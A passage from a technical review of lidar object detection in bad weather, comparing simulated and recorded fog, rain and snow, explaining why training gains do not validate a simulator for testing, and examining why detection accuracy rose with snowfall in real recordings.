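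The real recordings also have limitations. WADS-3D contains 30,104 labelled cars recorded in Michigan with a 64-beam Ouster sensor. Yang and Bos tested detectors trained on clear KITTI scans without retraining them, so the sensor and surroundings differed from the training data as well as the weather. For the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset, they first retrained the detectors on half of the scans with the snow points filtered out. SECOND-IoU led on both datasets, so the change of sensor alone is less likely to explain the ranking.

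Neither dataset includes the same scenes in clear weather, so the results don't show how much accuracy each detector lost to the snow. SECOND-IoU might simply be the most accurate of the five on these roads. Accuracy also rose as the snow got heavier, because cars in the snowier scans tended to have more points on them.

All these rankings cover fairly old detectors. SECOND was formally published in 2018, PointPillars and PointRCNN in 2019, PV-RCNN in 2020 and CenterPoint in 2021. PV-RCNN++, from 2022, is the newest lidar-only detector in any of the four studies. The 2026 study by Yang and Bos used designs from 2021 or earlier. A team considering a newer detector would have to test it directly, and could do so with the public code and data from Kong and colleagues and from Dong and colleagues.

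## Comparing simulated weather with measured weather

A metamorphic test in simulated fog is useful only if the detector would fail in a similar way in real fog. A simulation can resemble real weather in three respects, listed here from the least to the most relevant for testing:

1. Simulated and real scans have similar numbers of points and similar intensities at each distance.
2. Training a detector on simulated weather makes it more accurate in real weather.
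3. A detector makes the same errors on the same objects in simulated and real weather.

Most of the published evidence is about training detectors on simulated weather. The results are encouraging for fog and mixed for snow and rain, but they don't show whether the failures found in a simulated test would also occur in real weather.

### Similar points and intensities

In *Sunshine to Rainstorm*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared real rain in the Waymo dataset with 10,000 scans of simulated rain, which they generated with LISA, SPRAY (a spray simulator) and their own method, DRET. DRET uses a game engine to move the droplets that tyres throw up, sets their intensities with the fog equations described earlier, and deletes points too weak to detect.

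DRET came closest to real rain in overall intensity and in the number of points at each distance. SPRAY was far off because it doesn't calculate intensity for its droplets and never deletes weak points. LISA's intensities seemed the closest of the three for points that weren't rain, but Huang and colleagues attribute this to random variation in the rain rate. If so, chance might also explain part of DRET's good result. Real rain also makes up only 0.6% of the samples in this dataset.

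A simulator can match these averages perfectly and still make large errors. Suppose real rain removes 100 of the 1,000 points between 40 and 50 m, including all 30 points on a dark car. A simulator that removes 100 of the 1,000 points at random leaves about 27 on the car, so the detector misses the car only in real rain.

### Training on simulated fog and snow

Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors from scratch on 3,469 clear scans from Seeing Through Fog, then trained them again with simulated fog added. For each training scan, they picked the attenuation coefficient at random from six values between 0 (no fog) and 0.06. They tested the detectors on 786 scans of real dense fog and 946 of light fog. The table gives the AP for cars of moderate difficulty in dense fog, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

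| Detector | Trained on clear scans only | With the 2020 fog model | With the 2021 fog method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.00 | 46.60 | 47.38 |
| PointRCNN | 45.03 | 47.02 | 47.99 |
| SECOND | 42.99 | 43.58 | 44.01 |
| Part-A2 | 38.15 | 41.63 | 42.75 |
| PointPillars | 35.23 | 38.16 | 39.14 |

Their 2021 method improved every detector, by 2.8 points on average. The 2020 model, which they consider physically cruder, also improved every detector, by 1.9 points on average, so about two thirds of the benefit didn't depend on the better physics. In light fog the 2021 method added only 0.4 points on average, and PointRCNN and SECOND became slightly worse.

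These gains are small compared with the detectors' losses in dense fog. PV-RCNN scored 77.05 on clear test scans and 46.00 in dense fog, and training on simulated fog recovered 1.4 of those 31 points. Some of the loss may be unavoidable. The results for other road users are less consistent. PV-RCNN and Part-A2 became worse at finding pedestrians. The dense fog scans contain only 28 cyclists, so finding one more raises recall by 3.6 percentage points.

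In a small experiment on real false points in the same study, Hahner and colleagues kept only the points that appeared in both the strongest and the last returns. This filter raised the AP of the clear-weather detectors in dense fog by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The false points it removed therefore caused little of the loss for cars. But fog also produces false points among the last returns, so the filter probably left many of them in the scan.

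Hahner and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with their snow simulation, and the detectors again improved in real snow from the same dataset. Teufel, Gamerdinger and colleagues object in *Enhancing Robustness of LiDAR-Based Perception in Adverse Weather using Point Cloud Augmentations* that both studies combined the simulation with standard changes to the training data, such as flipping or scaling scans, so the effect of each change is unknown. In the fog study, at least, the detectors trained without simulated fog had the same standard changes, so the comparison measures what simulated fog added beyond those changes.

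Teufel and colleagues instead trained one detector, Voxel R-CNN, making one change at a time. They trained on half of the 6,306 clear scans in Seeing Through Fog and tested on real fog, snow and rain. Their weather simulations come from their own earlier work. The table gives the AP for cars of moderate difficulty at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Change to the training scans | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow | Rain |
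|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.74 | 20.50 | 11.37 | 19.97 | 17.67 |
| Standard set of changes | 32.32 | 27.49 | 16.89 | 28.26 | 23.93 |
| Random translation | **34.34** | **30.85** | 17.57 | **31.61** | **28.80** |
| Simulated fog | 32.13 | 29.51 | **20.89** | 29.43 | 26.84 |
| Simulated snow | 28.58 | 25.13 | 16.24 | 26.59 | 25.81 |
| Simulated rain | 24.28 | 20.55 | 9.44 | 21.18 | 14.56 |

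Teufel and colleagues report improvements of 4.00 points in fog, 3.35 in snow and 4.87 in rain over the standard set. Only the improvement in fog came from simulated weather. The other two came from random translation, which shifts the whole scan and its boxes by a metre or two. Training with simulated snow gave worse results in real snow than the standard set, and training with simulated rain gave worse results in real rain than leaving the training data unchanged.

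The measured benefit of simulated fog depends on the baseline. Compared with no changes, simulated fog raised AP by 9.0 to 9.5 points in every kind of weather, including clear, so most of that gain can't come from learning about fog. Compared with the standard set, it made almost no difference in clear weather but added 2.0 points in light fog and 4.0 in dense fog, which fits a detector that has learned something specific to fog.

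Both interpretations rely on optimistic figures, because Teufel and colleagues chose each simulation's settings based on results from the same real-weather data they then reported on. The rain results also come from only 118 scans.

The study gives some indication of which statistics a simulator should match. Teufel and colleagues had fitted their fog model to real fog in two ways. The first minimised the Chamfer distance, which measures how far each point in one scan is from the nearest point in the other. The second matched the density of points at each distance. Both simulators resembled real fog by the measure used to fit them, but training with the Chamfer fit gave an AP of 20.89 in dense fog, compared with 18.71 for the density fit.

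### Accuracy in real and simulated rain

Kilic and colleagues compared real and simulated rain more directly. They trained three detectors on Waymo and tested them on clear scans, real rainy scans and clear scans with simulated rain. They simulated the rain with LISA, the model by Goodin and colleagues, and the 2020 fog model, which they adapted to calculate attenuation from the rain rate. The table gives the AP for vehicles on clear scans and the number of points lost in each kind of rain.

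| Detector | AP on clear scans | Loss in real rain | Loss with the adapted 2020 model | Loss with LISA | Loss with the Goodin model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.37 | 18.4 | 7.6 | 29.5 | 47.8 |
| Part-A2 | 64.09 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 32.3 | 52.2 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.88 | 21.7 | 6.5 | 28.5 | 52.1 |

LISA overestimated the loss for every detector, by 7 to 17 points, and the adapted 2020 model underestimated it by 10 to 15. The 2020 model was closer to the measured loss for Part-A2 and, by a fraction of a point, for SECOND, while LISA was closer for PV-RCNN. The Goodin model overestimated the loss by 29 to 37 points. Kilic and colleagues describe LISA as more accurate than competing models, but they base this on physical arguments and leave experimental proof to future work.

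LISA also reversed the order of the three detectors by accuracy lost. PV-RCNN lost the most in real rain and the least with LISA, and Part-A2 did the opposite. A team that used LISA to pick the detector least affected by rain would have picked PV-RCNN, the one most affected by real rain. With only three detectors, the reversal could be a coincidence.

The real and simulated losses aren't strictly comparable, because the real rain fell on different streets with different traffic. Kilic and colleagues also didn't match their simulated rain, which averaged 20 mm/h, to the rain in the recordings, so LISA might overstate the loss because the simulated rain was heavier.

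The labels also differ. Waymo scores detectors at two levels, and Level 2 adds hard objects, such as those with five points or fewer. The table uses Level 1. Including the hard objects lowers SECOND's AP by 6.8 points on clear scans but by only 0.6 in real rain, so the rainy scans seem to contain few labelled hard objects. One likely reason is that people can't label a car that rain has hidden from the sensor. The simulated scans keep their clear-weather labels, so their scores include unavoidable misses that the real recordings leave out, which exaggerates the simulated loss.

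AP also does not show which kind of error rain causes. Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of Voxel R-CNN on Waymo in sunny and rainy weather. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, recall fell only from 84.1% to 80.0%, but precision fell from 44.8% to 32.3%. For every 100 correct boxes, false boxes rose from 123 to 210. They attribute many of the false boxes to dense spray around moving vehicles. A simulator that mainly deletes and dims points would lower recall more than precision. It could produce the same loss in AP as real rain while testing mainly for missed objects instead of false boxes.

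### Why better training doesn't mean better tests

Kilic and colleagues also retrained the three detectors on each kind of simulated rain and tested them again in real rain. Training on LISA's simulated rain improved all three, by 5.7 points for SECOND, 2.3 for Part-A2 and 2.8 for PV-RCNN. But PV-RCNN's largest gain, 4.5 points, came from training on the Goodin model's rain, although that model had overestimated PV-RCNN's loss in rain by 30 points. The same training made Part-A2 worse by 14 points.

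Training on inaccurately simulated rain can improve a detector, because any change that stops the network from relying on dense, clean scans may help in bad weather, even if it is unrealistic. A simulator used for testing has to be realistic enough to remove the right points from the right objects.

Suppose real rain removes points mainly from cars beyond 50 m, but a simulator removes them from cars at every distance. Training on the simulated scans teaches the detector to recognise cars from few points, which is useful in real rain. But in a test with the same simulator, the detector may miss cars at 20 m that it would detect in real rain. Conversely, a perfect simulator of very thick fog might be useless for training, because the cars in its scans have no points left to learn from.

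In *WILD SAM*, Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha (2026) provide further evidence that a training gain doesn't depend on simulating the weather accurately. They trained detectors on summer scans from Michigan State University's MSU-4S dataset and tested them on rainy and snowy scans. When they added LISA's snow to the training data, Voxel R-CNN's mean AP over cars, pedestrians and bikes in real snow rose from 24.33 to 31.97. When they added LISA's rain, PV-RCNN++'s mean AP in real rain fell from 21.40 to 20.19. Because they used a different detector for each kind of weather, it isn't clear whether the detector or the weather caused the difference.

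The training gain also hardly depended on the amount of simulated snow. Precipitation rates of 5, 10 and 20 mm/h gave mean APs of 31.97, 32.53 and 30.59. A tester needs to know which simulated severity corresponds to the real weather, but can't determine that from these results.

### The same failures on the same objects

To see whether a simulator produces realistic failures, a tester needs recordings of the same objects in clear and bad weather. Kilic and colleagues called for such recordings, with natural rain and every object in the same position, but in 2021 they knew of no public dataset that offered them. In 2026, Anand and colleagues still listed the lack of recordings of one scene in different weather as an obstacle to evaluation.

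A team can make such recordings on a small scale by parking the test car beside a row of parked cars and recording them first on a dry day and then in rain. It runs the detector on the rainy scans and on dry scans with simulated rain, and compares the results car by car. Suppose the detector finds 100 cars on the dry day, and then finds 80 of them in each kind of rain:

| | Missed in real rain | Found in real rain |
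|---|---|---|
| **Missed in simulated rain** | 4 | 16 |
| **Found in simulated rain** | 16 | 64 |

The simulator predicts the overall loss exactly, but it is mostly wrong about which cars are missed. The detector misses 20 cars in simulated rain and 20 in real rain, but only four are the same, so 16 of the simulated failures don't happen in real rain and 16 of the real ones don't appear in the simulation. We would expect about four shared misses (the top left cell) even if the misses in real and simulated rain were unrelated, because 20% of 20 is four.

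The comparison should group cars by distance. Detectors miss distant cars more often in any weather, so even with a poor simulator, a car at 70 m will be harder to find than one at 10 m, just as in real rain. Agreement between simulated and real results for cars at similar distances is better evidence that the simulator is accurate. The tester should also compare false boxes, since the results from Huang and colleagues suggest that they are the main problem in rain. A scene of parked cars contains no tyre spray, so it can't test how well a simulator reproduces spray.

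### What fog and rain chambers can calibrate

In a chamber, researchers can record the same objects with and without fog. Hahner and colleagues cite LIBRE, a 2020 study of several lidars, as an example that used both fog and rain.

The simplest quantity to measure is the attenuation coefficient. The tester records panels at several distances in clear air, then fills the chamber with fog and records them again. If the sensor also multiplies all its intensities by a gain $g$ in fog, then a panel at range $R$ satisfies

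$$\ln\frac{I_{\text{fog}}}{I_{\text{clear}}} = \ln g - 2\alpha R$$

Two panels are enough to find both unknowns. Suppose a panel at 10 m keeps 66% of its intensity and one at 25 m keeps 27%. The logarithm of the fraction kept falls by 0.89 over 15 m, so $\alpha$ is 0.03 per metre and the gain is 1.2. Using only the nearer panel and ignoring the gain would give an $\alpha$ of 0.021, about a third too low. The method assumes that the gain is the same for both panels, which may not be true for a sensor with unpublished adjustments, such as the HDL-64E.

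The same set-up can supply other simulator settings that are usually guessed. Thickening the fog until each panel disappears gives the weakest detectable return. Removing the panels and pointing the sensor down the open length of the chamber shows where false points appear and how bright they are, both of which depend on the backscattering coefficient and the overlap between the laser and the receiver. The spread of the points on a flat panel gives the range error.

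Measurements in a rain chamber could explain why the Goodin model's attenuation coefficient is 27 times the one in the formula Kilic and colleagues use. In rain of 10 mm/h, the return from a panel 25 m away should keep 93% of its intensity according to the formula, but 14% according to the Goodin model. If the tester measures one panel under a shelter and another in the open, the dry panel shows the effect of rain in the air alone, and the difference between the two shows the effect of a wet surface.

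However, chambers are short. The one used for the 2020 fog model is 30 m long, and small measurement errors at that distance grow when a simulator extrapolates to longer distances. If the measured return at 30 m is 5% too high, the predicted return at 100 m is 18% too high, because $1.05^{100/30} = 1.18$. Some effects also occur only at distances longer than the chamber. In the earlier example with a visibility of 50 m, fog starts to replace points on ordinary surfaces at 36 m. To observe this in the chamber, a tester would have to use thicker fog and assume that the same equations hold in thinner fog.

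Artificial rain may also differ from natural rain because drops that fall only a few metres may still be speeding up when they reach the beam. At the same rain rate, slower drops mean more water in the air, so the tester should measure drop size and speed as well as the rate.

### Simulators that learn from real weather

Intensity is the hardest part to model physically, because it depends on wet surfaces and on electronics that manufacturers keep secret. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to simulate it in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their system, PICWGAN, starts with a clear scan from a virtual environment and uses LISA's model to delete points and add false ones. The network then sets each point's intensity from its range, the surface material and the beam's angle of incidence.

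They trained the network against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real scans. The real snow scans came from the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions (CADC) dataset and the real rain scans from the Boreas dataset.

The learned intensities seem much closer to real ones than the physically simulated ones do, but the two figures behind this comparison come from different tests. Anand and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For snow, it was 10.48 between the physical simulation and CADC, and 0.27 for PICWGAN's output. To get the lower figure, they trained and tested the network on real CADC scans alone, so the test did not cover its intended task of turning virtual scans into realistic ones. They also report a mean squared error of 0.0010 for snow as a deviation of 0.10%, but the typical error is the square root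 of 0.0010, or about 3% of the full intensity range.

The detection results are more modest. The table shows PV-RCNN's AP for cars in real CADC snow at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Training scans | AP |
|---|---|
| 4,000 virtual, physical intensities | 4.08 |
| 4,000 virtual, learned intensities | 5.98 |
| 2,000 real | 29.58 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 virtual, physical intensities | 30.35 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 virtual, learned intensities | 37.73 |
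| 4,000 real | 45.18 |

On their own, the learned scans are almost as poor a substitute for real snow as the physical ones. Mixed with real scans, they add 8.2 points, while the physical ones add 0.8. Because Boreas has no box labels, the team tested detectors only on simulated rain, so those results don't show how well the method works in real rain.

ReaLiTy, the system mentioned earlier for converting intensities between sensors, can also add snow and rain to real clear-weather scans. After training on clear KITTI scans, PV-RCNN's AP for cars was 6.8 in CADC snow. Training on the same scans with ReaLiTy's snow added raised it to 28.4, compared with 47.9 after training on real snow. Anand and colleagues didn't test LISA's snow without the learned intensities, so it's unknown how much the learning contributed. They judged the rain only by eye.

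The gain of 21.6 points is far larger than any that Hahner and colleagues found in fog, probably because KITTI and CADC differ in their sensors as well as in snow. A network trained to make KITTI scans look like CADC scans learns both differences, and a detector benefits from both.

This is an advantage for training but a problem for a metamorphic test, because if the detector misses a car after the transformation, the tester can't tell whether the snow or the change of sensor caused the miss. One solution is to convert the clear scan to the new sensor's intensities first, use the result as the source scan, and then add the snow. This requires clear scans from the same sensor that recorded the snow.

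Another question is whether the learned transformation still follows a physical law. PICWGAN includes the law as a penalty during training. For each point, it calculates a physical intensity

$$I_{\text{phys}} = \frac{\rho \cos\theta}{R}\, e^{-2\alpha R}$$

where $\rho$ is the reflectance of the material and $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. The training then minimises

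$$L = L_{\text{real}} + 10\, L_{\text{cycle}} + 10\, L_{\text{phys}}$$

Here $L_{\text{real}}$ is low when the output is hard to tell from a real scan, $L_{\text{cycle}}$ is low when the network can convert a scan to the other domain and back without changing it, and $L_{\text{phys}}$ is the average difference between the network's intensities and those given by the physical formula. The network can depart from the formula for any point in the scan if doing so makes the scan more realistic. It must do this for some points to be useful, because otherwise the formula alone would give the same result.

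The formula is also only approximate. It makes intensity fall with distance rather than with the square of distance. The paper fixes the precipitation rate at 30 mm/h and takes $\alpha$ from a formula that gives decibels per kilometre, but it doesn't mention converting the units. With the full conversion, the signal from a surface 50 m away keeps 75% of its intensity. If the team converted kilometres to metres without converting the decibels, the signal would keep 28%.

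A tester can still require the detector to find the same objects, because the network changes only intensities and leaves every car where it was. But a stated severity no longer corresponds to a known change in the scan. Doubling $\alpha$ in a physical simulator has a known effect on every point, whereas with a learned simulator the tester has to measure whether heavier rain produces weaker returns and whether a number plate still returns more light than a dark coat. If a network also generated the positions of the points, it could add or erase a car, and the tester would have to check whether the detector should still find the same objects.

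Khatounabadi and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using real scans. They run a detector on unlabelled rainy or snowy recordings and treat its boxes as labels. If a box contains few points (fewer than 50 for a car), they move the points onto the surface of a typical object of that class. Training with these scans raised the mean AP of PV-RCNN++ in real rain from 21.40 to 25.42, and adding LISA's simulated rain raised it only to 25.55. In snow, LISA alone did better than the real scans (31.97 compared with 30.33). The approach is useful for training but doesn't produce follow-up scans for metamorphic tests, because the rainy recordings have no clear-weather counterparts.

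Adding weather as an input to a neural network doesn't always improve its predictions of lidar intensity in rain. Yang and colleagues, who simulate rain and spray in a virtual environment, trained a network on real Waymo scans to predict intensity from colour, distance and object type. Adding weather as an input reduced the overall error from 0.0871 to 0.0848. In light rain the error stayed at 0.0721, and in heavy rain it rose from 0.0685 to 0.0700, so the improvement came from other weather. With a wider field of view, the weather input reduced the error slightly in both light and heavy rain.

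### Validating a simulator for one sensor

Before counting failures, a tester can check the simulator against the sensor that recorded the source scans:

1. **Run it with no weather.** The output should match the source scan. If points disappear, correct the detection threshold or the handling of zero intensities.
2. **Check the units.** Confirm that $\alpha$ is per metre and that the simulator expects the sensor's intensity scale, then calculate a few points by hand.
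3. **Calibrate the settings.** Measure attenuation, gain, the weakest detectable return and the position of false points, in a chamber or with panels outdoors. Record the visibility or rain rate each time.
4. **Compare new scans.** Use real bad-weather scans that played no part in the calibration. Compare points and intensities separately for roads, cars and reflective surfaces at each distance, because a single average can hide opposite errors.
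5. **Measure the normal variation.** Record the same parked cars twice in clear weather and twice in similar rain. The simulator can't be expected to agree with real rain more closely than two real recordings agree with each other.
6. **Compare failures object by object.** Count how many simulated misses and false boxes also occur in real weather, and how many real ones the simulator overlooks. Use at least two detectors of different designs, and check that the simulator puts them in the right order.
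7. **Set the pass mark in advance and collect enough cases.** If 40 of 50 simulated failures also occur in real weather, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Fifty scans of the same missed car count as one case.
8. **Limit the tests to what the comparison covered.** If the real recordings include cars up to 60 m away in rain of up to 10 mm/h, report failures at 90 m or in heavier rain separately as unconfirmed. Repeat the comparison after a change of sensor or an update to its software.

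## Effects the physical models leave out

Even a simulator that passes all these checks reproduces only the effects its designers included. The snow simulators described earlier add falling flakes, and one also wets the road, but they leave every car clean and dry. Recordings of real snow suggest that what is on the cars could matter as much as the snow falling between them and the sensor.

### Accuracy that rose with snowfall

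Yang and Bos ranked five detectors in real snow and measured how accuracy changed with the amount of snow. To gauge snowfall, they counted the snow points in each scan, using two filters to find them. The first, from *DSOR* (Kurup and Bos, 2021), selects points that are unusually far from their neighbours, allowing for the wider gaps at long range. The second keeps only the selected points with low intensity, which is typical of snowflakes.

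The scans in WADS-3D contained 764 to 19,386 snow points, averaging 9% of the point cloud. Those in CADC contained 142 to 4,447 snow points, averaging 6.7%. Yang and Bos sorted each dataset's scans into groups from lightest to heaviest snow, with about the same number of labelled cars in each group.

On WADS-3D, AP rose with snowfall for all five detectors. On CADC it fluctuated more from group to group but also tended to rise. The detectors missed fewer cars in the heavier snow, while the number of false boxes went up and down, so the improvement came almost entirely from recall.

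Yang and Bos then deleted the snow points and ran the detectors again. This raised AP on WADS-3D by 6.72% on average (they don't say whether this is relative or in AP points) but made hardly any difference on CADC. On both datasets, AP still rose from the group with the lightest snow to the group with the heaviest. Airborne snow therefore lowered AP, at least on WADS-3D, but something else that came with heavier snow raised it by more.

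They attribute this to cars in the snowier scans having more points on them. The linear correlation between snowfall and the average number of points per car was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. On CADC, the points on cars were also brighter in heavier snow, with a correlation of 0.69. A separate statistical model predicted whether a detector would find a given car mainly from the number of points on the car and, for WADS-3D, its distance, while snowfall contributed almost nothing.

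### How snow could make a car easier to detect

Yang and Bos suggest that snow on a car adds volume and scatters light more evenly than paint does. Smooth paint acts partly like a mirror, so a pulse that hits a bonnet at a shallow angle mostly bounces away from the sensor, whereas snow scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor.

For distant cars, snow covering dark paint probably matters more than the height it adds. A 10 cm layer of snow on the roof of a car 1.5 m tall makes its rear about 7% taller and should add about 7% more points. With LISA's settings for KITTI, covering dark paint with snow would extend the range at which the sensor can detect the surface from 28 m to 120 m. A black car 50 m away could go from returning almost no points to returning a full set wherever snow covered it.

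Some direct evidence supports both effects. For *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), the same two researchers recorded snow-covered and clean cars with four different lidars. The snow-covered cars returned more points and higher intensities, especially at long range and where the beam met the surface at a shallow angle. These results support the mechanism but don't prove that it caused the trend in the driving data, because the analysis of WADS-3D and CADC included no measure of how much snow lay on each car.

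Yang and Bos also considered two other possibilities. First, snow might smooth out bushes and road edges, making cars stand out better. This should reduce the number of false boxes in heavy snow, but the number did not fall steadily. Second, flakes very close to a car might count as points on the car. The trend survived the removal of snow points, which seems to be evidence against this. However, the first filter looks for isolated points, and a flake just above a bonnet has many neighbours, so the filter may have left those flakes in place.

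Simulators that alter clear scans can't reproduce the way accumulated snow can make a car easier to see. The snowfall method by Hahner and colleagues weakens points or moves them to a snowflake, so a clean black car with five points in the source scan has at most five in the follow-up scan. Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) note in *How Hard is Snow?* that nobody had yet modelled accumulated snow on roads and objects. A tester could brighten the existing points on a car's upper surfaces, but would have to invent the points that the clean paint never returned.

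If the explanation is right, a test in simulated snow overstates how often a detector misses snow-covered cars, and a miss at 50 m might not happen in a real snowstorm. The test may not overstate misses of cars that have just left a garage or shed their snow on a fast road.

### Other explanations for the trend

The finding is observational, so the cars in the snowier scans could have been easier to detect for reasons unrelated to snow on their paint.

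One possibility is that people can't label a car that snow has hidden. Suppose 100 cars are labeled in light snow, half near the sensor with 300 points each and half far away with 20 each. The average is 160 points. Heavy snow removes a tenth of the points from every car and makes 40 of the far ones too indistinct to label. The remaining 60 cars average 228 points, even though each has lost points. If the detector finds 90% of near cars and 30% of far ones in both conditions, its recall rises from 60% to 80%.

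If this explanation is right, labelled cars should be closer on average in heavy snow. On WADS-3D, distance fell slightly as snowfall rose (correlation −0.28), but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. The published significance levels match correlations calculated from only 10 group averages on WADS-3D and 15 on CADC, so a substantial fall in distance remains possible. Labellers of the original WADS scans could overlay several scans, which would have helped them find hidden parked cars. Counting the labelled cars per scan in each group would show whether cars were disappearing from the labels.

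The streets may also have differed. Kurup and Bos divided WADS into sequences of about 100 consecutive scans, so the 2,050 scans in WADS-3D would fill only about 20 sequences. CADC has 74 sequences recorded on three days. If the heaviest snow fell while the test car was passing a row of unobstructed parked cars, those cars would have many points in any weather. The side of a typical car is also about 2.4 times as long as its rear is wide, so a car seen side-on returns more than twice as many points as one seen from behind at the same distance.

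The snowfall measure may also count other objects as snow. In tests by Kurup and Bos on labelled scans, the DSOR filter removed 95.6% of the snow points, but only 65.1% of the points it removed were snow. The rest included treetops, poles and power lines. In a scan with 5,000 snow points, the filter would remove about 4,800 of them and 2,600 other points. The second filter should restore many of those other points, but a street with many trees could still appear snowier than it was. CADC has no labels for snow points (*LIORNet*, 2026), so nobody can check the counts there in the same way.

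Retraining the detectors for CADC's 32-beam sensor also complicates the results. The filter removed airborne snow from the training half of the scans but not the snow on cars, so the detectors may have learned what snow-covered cars look like. The scans are also only about 0.3 seconds apart. If the researchers split them individually rather than by drive, the same parked cars would appear in both halves, in almost the same positions. Neither problem affects WADS-3D, where the detectors had trained only on clear KITTI scans and the trend was steadier than on CADC.

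Finally, the WADS-3D labels cover only cars. A pedestrian has much less surface for snow to collect on, and Yang and Bos leave open whether the effect of falling snow outweighs any benefit for smaller objects. Their results therefore don't justify excusing a missed pedestrian in simulated snow.

### Losses in other studies of real snow

*Understanding LiDAR Performance for Autonomous Vehicles Under Snowfall Conditions* (Sun et al., 2024) reported that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50% in heavy snow. Yang and Bos object that this analysis combined four datasets recorded with different lidars, including WADS and CADC, so part of the drop could come from differences between the sensors. The objection is reasonable, but we can't infer from it how large the drop would have been with one sensor, and the 50% figure is the worst case, not the average.

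Tang and colleagues made a closer comparison using their dataset CADC+, which pairs each snowy CADC drive with a clear-weather drive by the same vehicle, usually on the same road. The clear drives also took place in winter, some within a day of a snowy one. The team couldn't find a close match for 21 of the 74 snowy drives, so they paired those with drives in similar surroundings.

The detector tested was VoxelNeXt, a 2023 voxel detector that combines five consecutive scans. The table gives its AP for cars. The versions in the last two rows were also trained on unlabelled scans, with boxes from an earlier version of the detector as labels.

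| Training scans | AP in clear weather | AP in snow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 73.51 | 64.16 | 9.35 |
| Snowy | 69.16 | 67.39 | 1.77 |
| Clear, with unlabelled scans | 74.46 | 67.88 | 6.58 |
| Snowy, with unlabelled scans | 73.06 | 70.78 | 2.28 |

Every version did worse in snow, but training on snow narrowed the gap considerably. Part of the loss therefore comes from unfamiliar data, which retraining can address, and part seems to come from information that the snow removes.

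These losses don't directly contradict the rising trend. Tang and colleagues compared clear weather with snow, while Yang and Bos compared lighter and heavier snow and had no clear scans of the same places. Accuracy could fall when snow starts and partly recover as the snow builds up on cars.

Cars in the clear and snowy halves of CADC+ have almost the same distribution of point counts, which is harder to reconcile with the explanation by Yang and Bos. If snow on cars added many points, cars in the snowy half should have more. But falling snow could have removed about as many points as the snow on the cars added, or some cars in the clear winter scans might still have carried snow from an earlier fall. The result therefore weakens the explanation but can't rule it out without a record of which cars had snow on them.

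Tang and colleagues also found that deleting airborne snow doesn't make a snowy scan equivalent to a clear one. A detector trained on snowy scans cleaned with LiSnowNet, a neural network, scored 68.82 in clear weather, close to the 69.16 from training on the uncleaned scans and well below the 73.51 from training on scans recorded in clear weather. Possible reasons include snow on cars and roads, weakened returns, and mistakes by the filter.

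CADC+ could help settle the question. A researcher could group its closely matched pairs by the amount of snow in the snowy drive and run one detector on both drives in each pair. If AP is also highest on the clear partners of the snowiest drives, the streets and traffic explain the trend. If AP rises with the amount of snow only in the snowy drives, snow is the more likely cause.

Sim4CamSens' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* averaged 100 scans of one unchanged scene and found that both the mean range of the points and its spread were smaller in heavy snow than in clear weather. Existing simulators reproduce this by moving distant points to nearby flakes. They probably model snow in the air correctly but its effects on surfaces incompletely.

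### The likely direction of other errors

A test is too harsh if the simulation makes detection harder than real weather would, and too lenient if it makes detection easier. The same omission can have opposite effects on missed objects and false detections. The directions in the table (too harsh or too lenient) are mostly inferred from the physics and from small sets of measurements, because few studies have tested these effects on a detector separately.

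| Omitted effect | Test for missed objects | Test for false objects |
|---|---|---|
| Snow on cars | Too harsh | Unclear |
| Snowbanks and snow on the road | Unclear | Probably too lenient |
| Water on cars | Too lenient | Little effect |
| Patchy fog | Too harsh on average, too lenient behind the thickest patches | Too harsh if the air near the sensor is clear |
| Changes over successive scans | Too harsh for brief losses, too lenient for lasting ones | Too harsh for brief false points, too lenient for lasting ones |
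| Several faults at once | Too lenient | Too lenient |
| Filtering inside the sensor | Too lenient if it deletes real points | Too harsh if it deletes false points |

**Snow on the ground** can brighten the road in a lidar scan, whereas the film of water that Hahner and colleagues simulate dims it. In lidar images from *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), patches of snow have higher intensities than the surrounding road. Snowbanks also line both edges of the road in the same recordings, but a source scan recorded in summer contains none. A bank can be as tall as a car, and a detector trained on clear streets might mistake one for a vehicle.

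**Wet cars** return less light if the water sends some of it away from the sensor. The wet-ground alteration used by Kong and colleagues changes only points on the ground, and LISA models only the rain in the air. The model by Goodin and colleagues may include some of this effect. Suppose a film of water halves a car's reflectivity from 0.2 to 0.1. With LISA's threshold for KITTI, the car would disappear beyond 40 m instead of 57 m, even with no rain between it and the sensor. Rain of 10 mm/h in the air would reduce the limit for a dry car only to 52 m.

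Road tests suggest that tracking accuracy depends on which surfaces are wet. Radecki, Campbell and Matzen (2016), in *All Weather Perception*, tracked a car and pedestrians with lidar and radar. The average range error was 0.70 m in cloudy weather on wet ground and 1.44 m in sunshine. They tentatively suggest that the car and pedestrians were dry and so stood out against the wet background, which returned less light. In continuous rain, the car and pedestrians would be wet too.

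**Patchy fog** lets through more light on average than uniform fog containing the same number of droplets. Suppose fog with an α of 0.06 per metre fills half the directions around a sensor and the other half are clear. A uniform simulation would use the average α, 0.03, and the return from every surface 30 m away would fall to 17% of its clear-air strength. In the patchy fog, half the surfaces would give full-strength returns and half would give 2.7%, for an average of 51%. The simulation therefore weakens returns too much in the clear directions and too little behind the fog, where the detector is most likely to miss a car.

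The position of the fog also determines where false points appear. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes a doughnut-shaped ring of points that forms when fog surrounds a lidar. Fog that starts farther ahead wouldn't produce this ring, but a simulation that assumes uniform fog might. Airborne snow can be patchy too. When Radecki and colleagues followed another car in snow, their tracker reported dozens of phantom objects in the plume behind that car, although the camera could see the car clearly. A simulator that spreads snowflakes evenly would not reproduce this problem.

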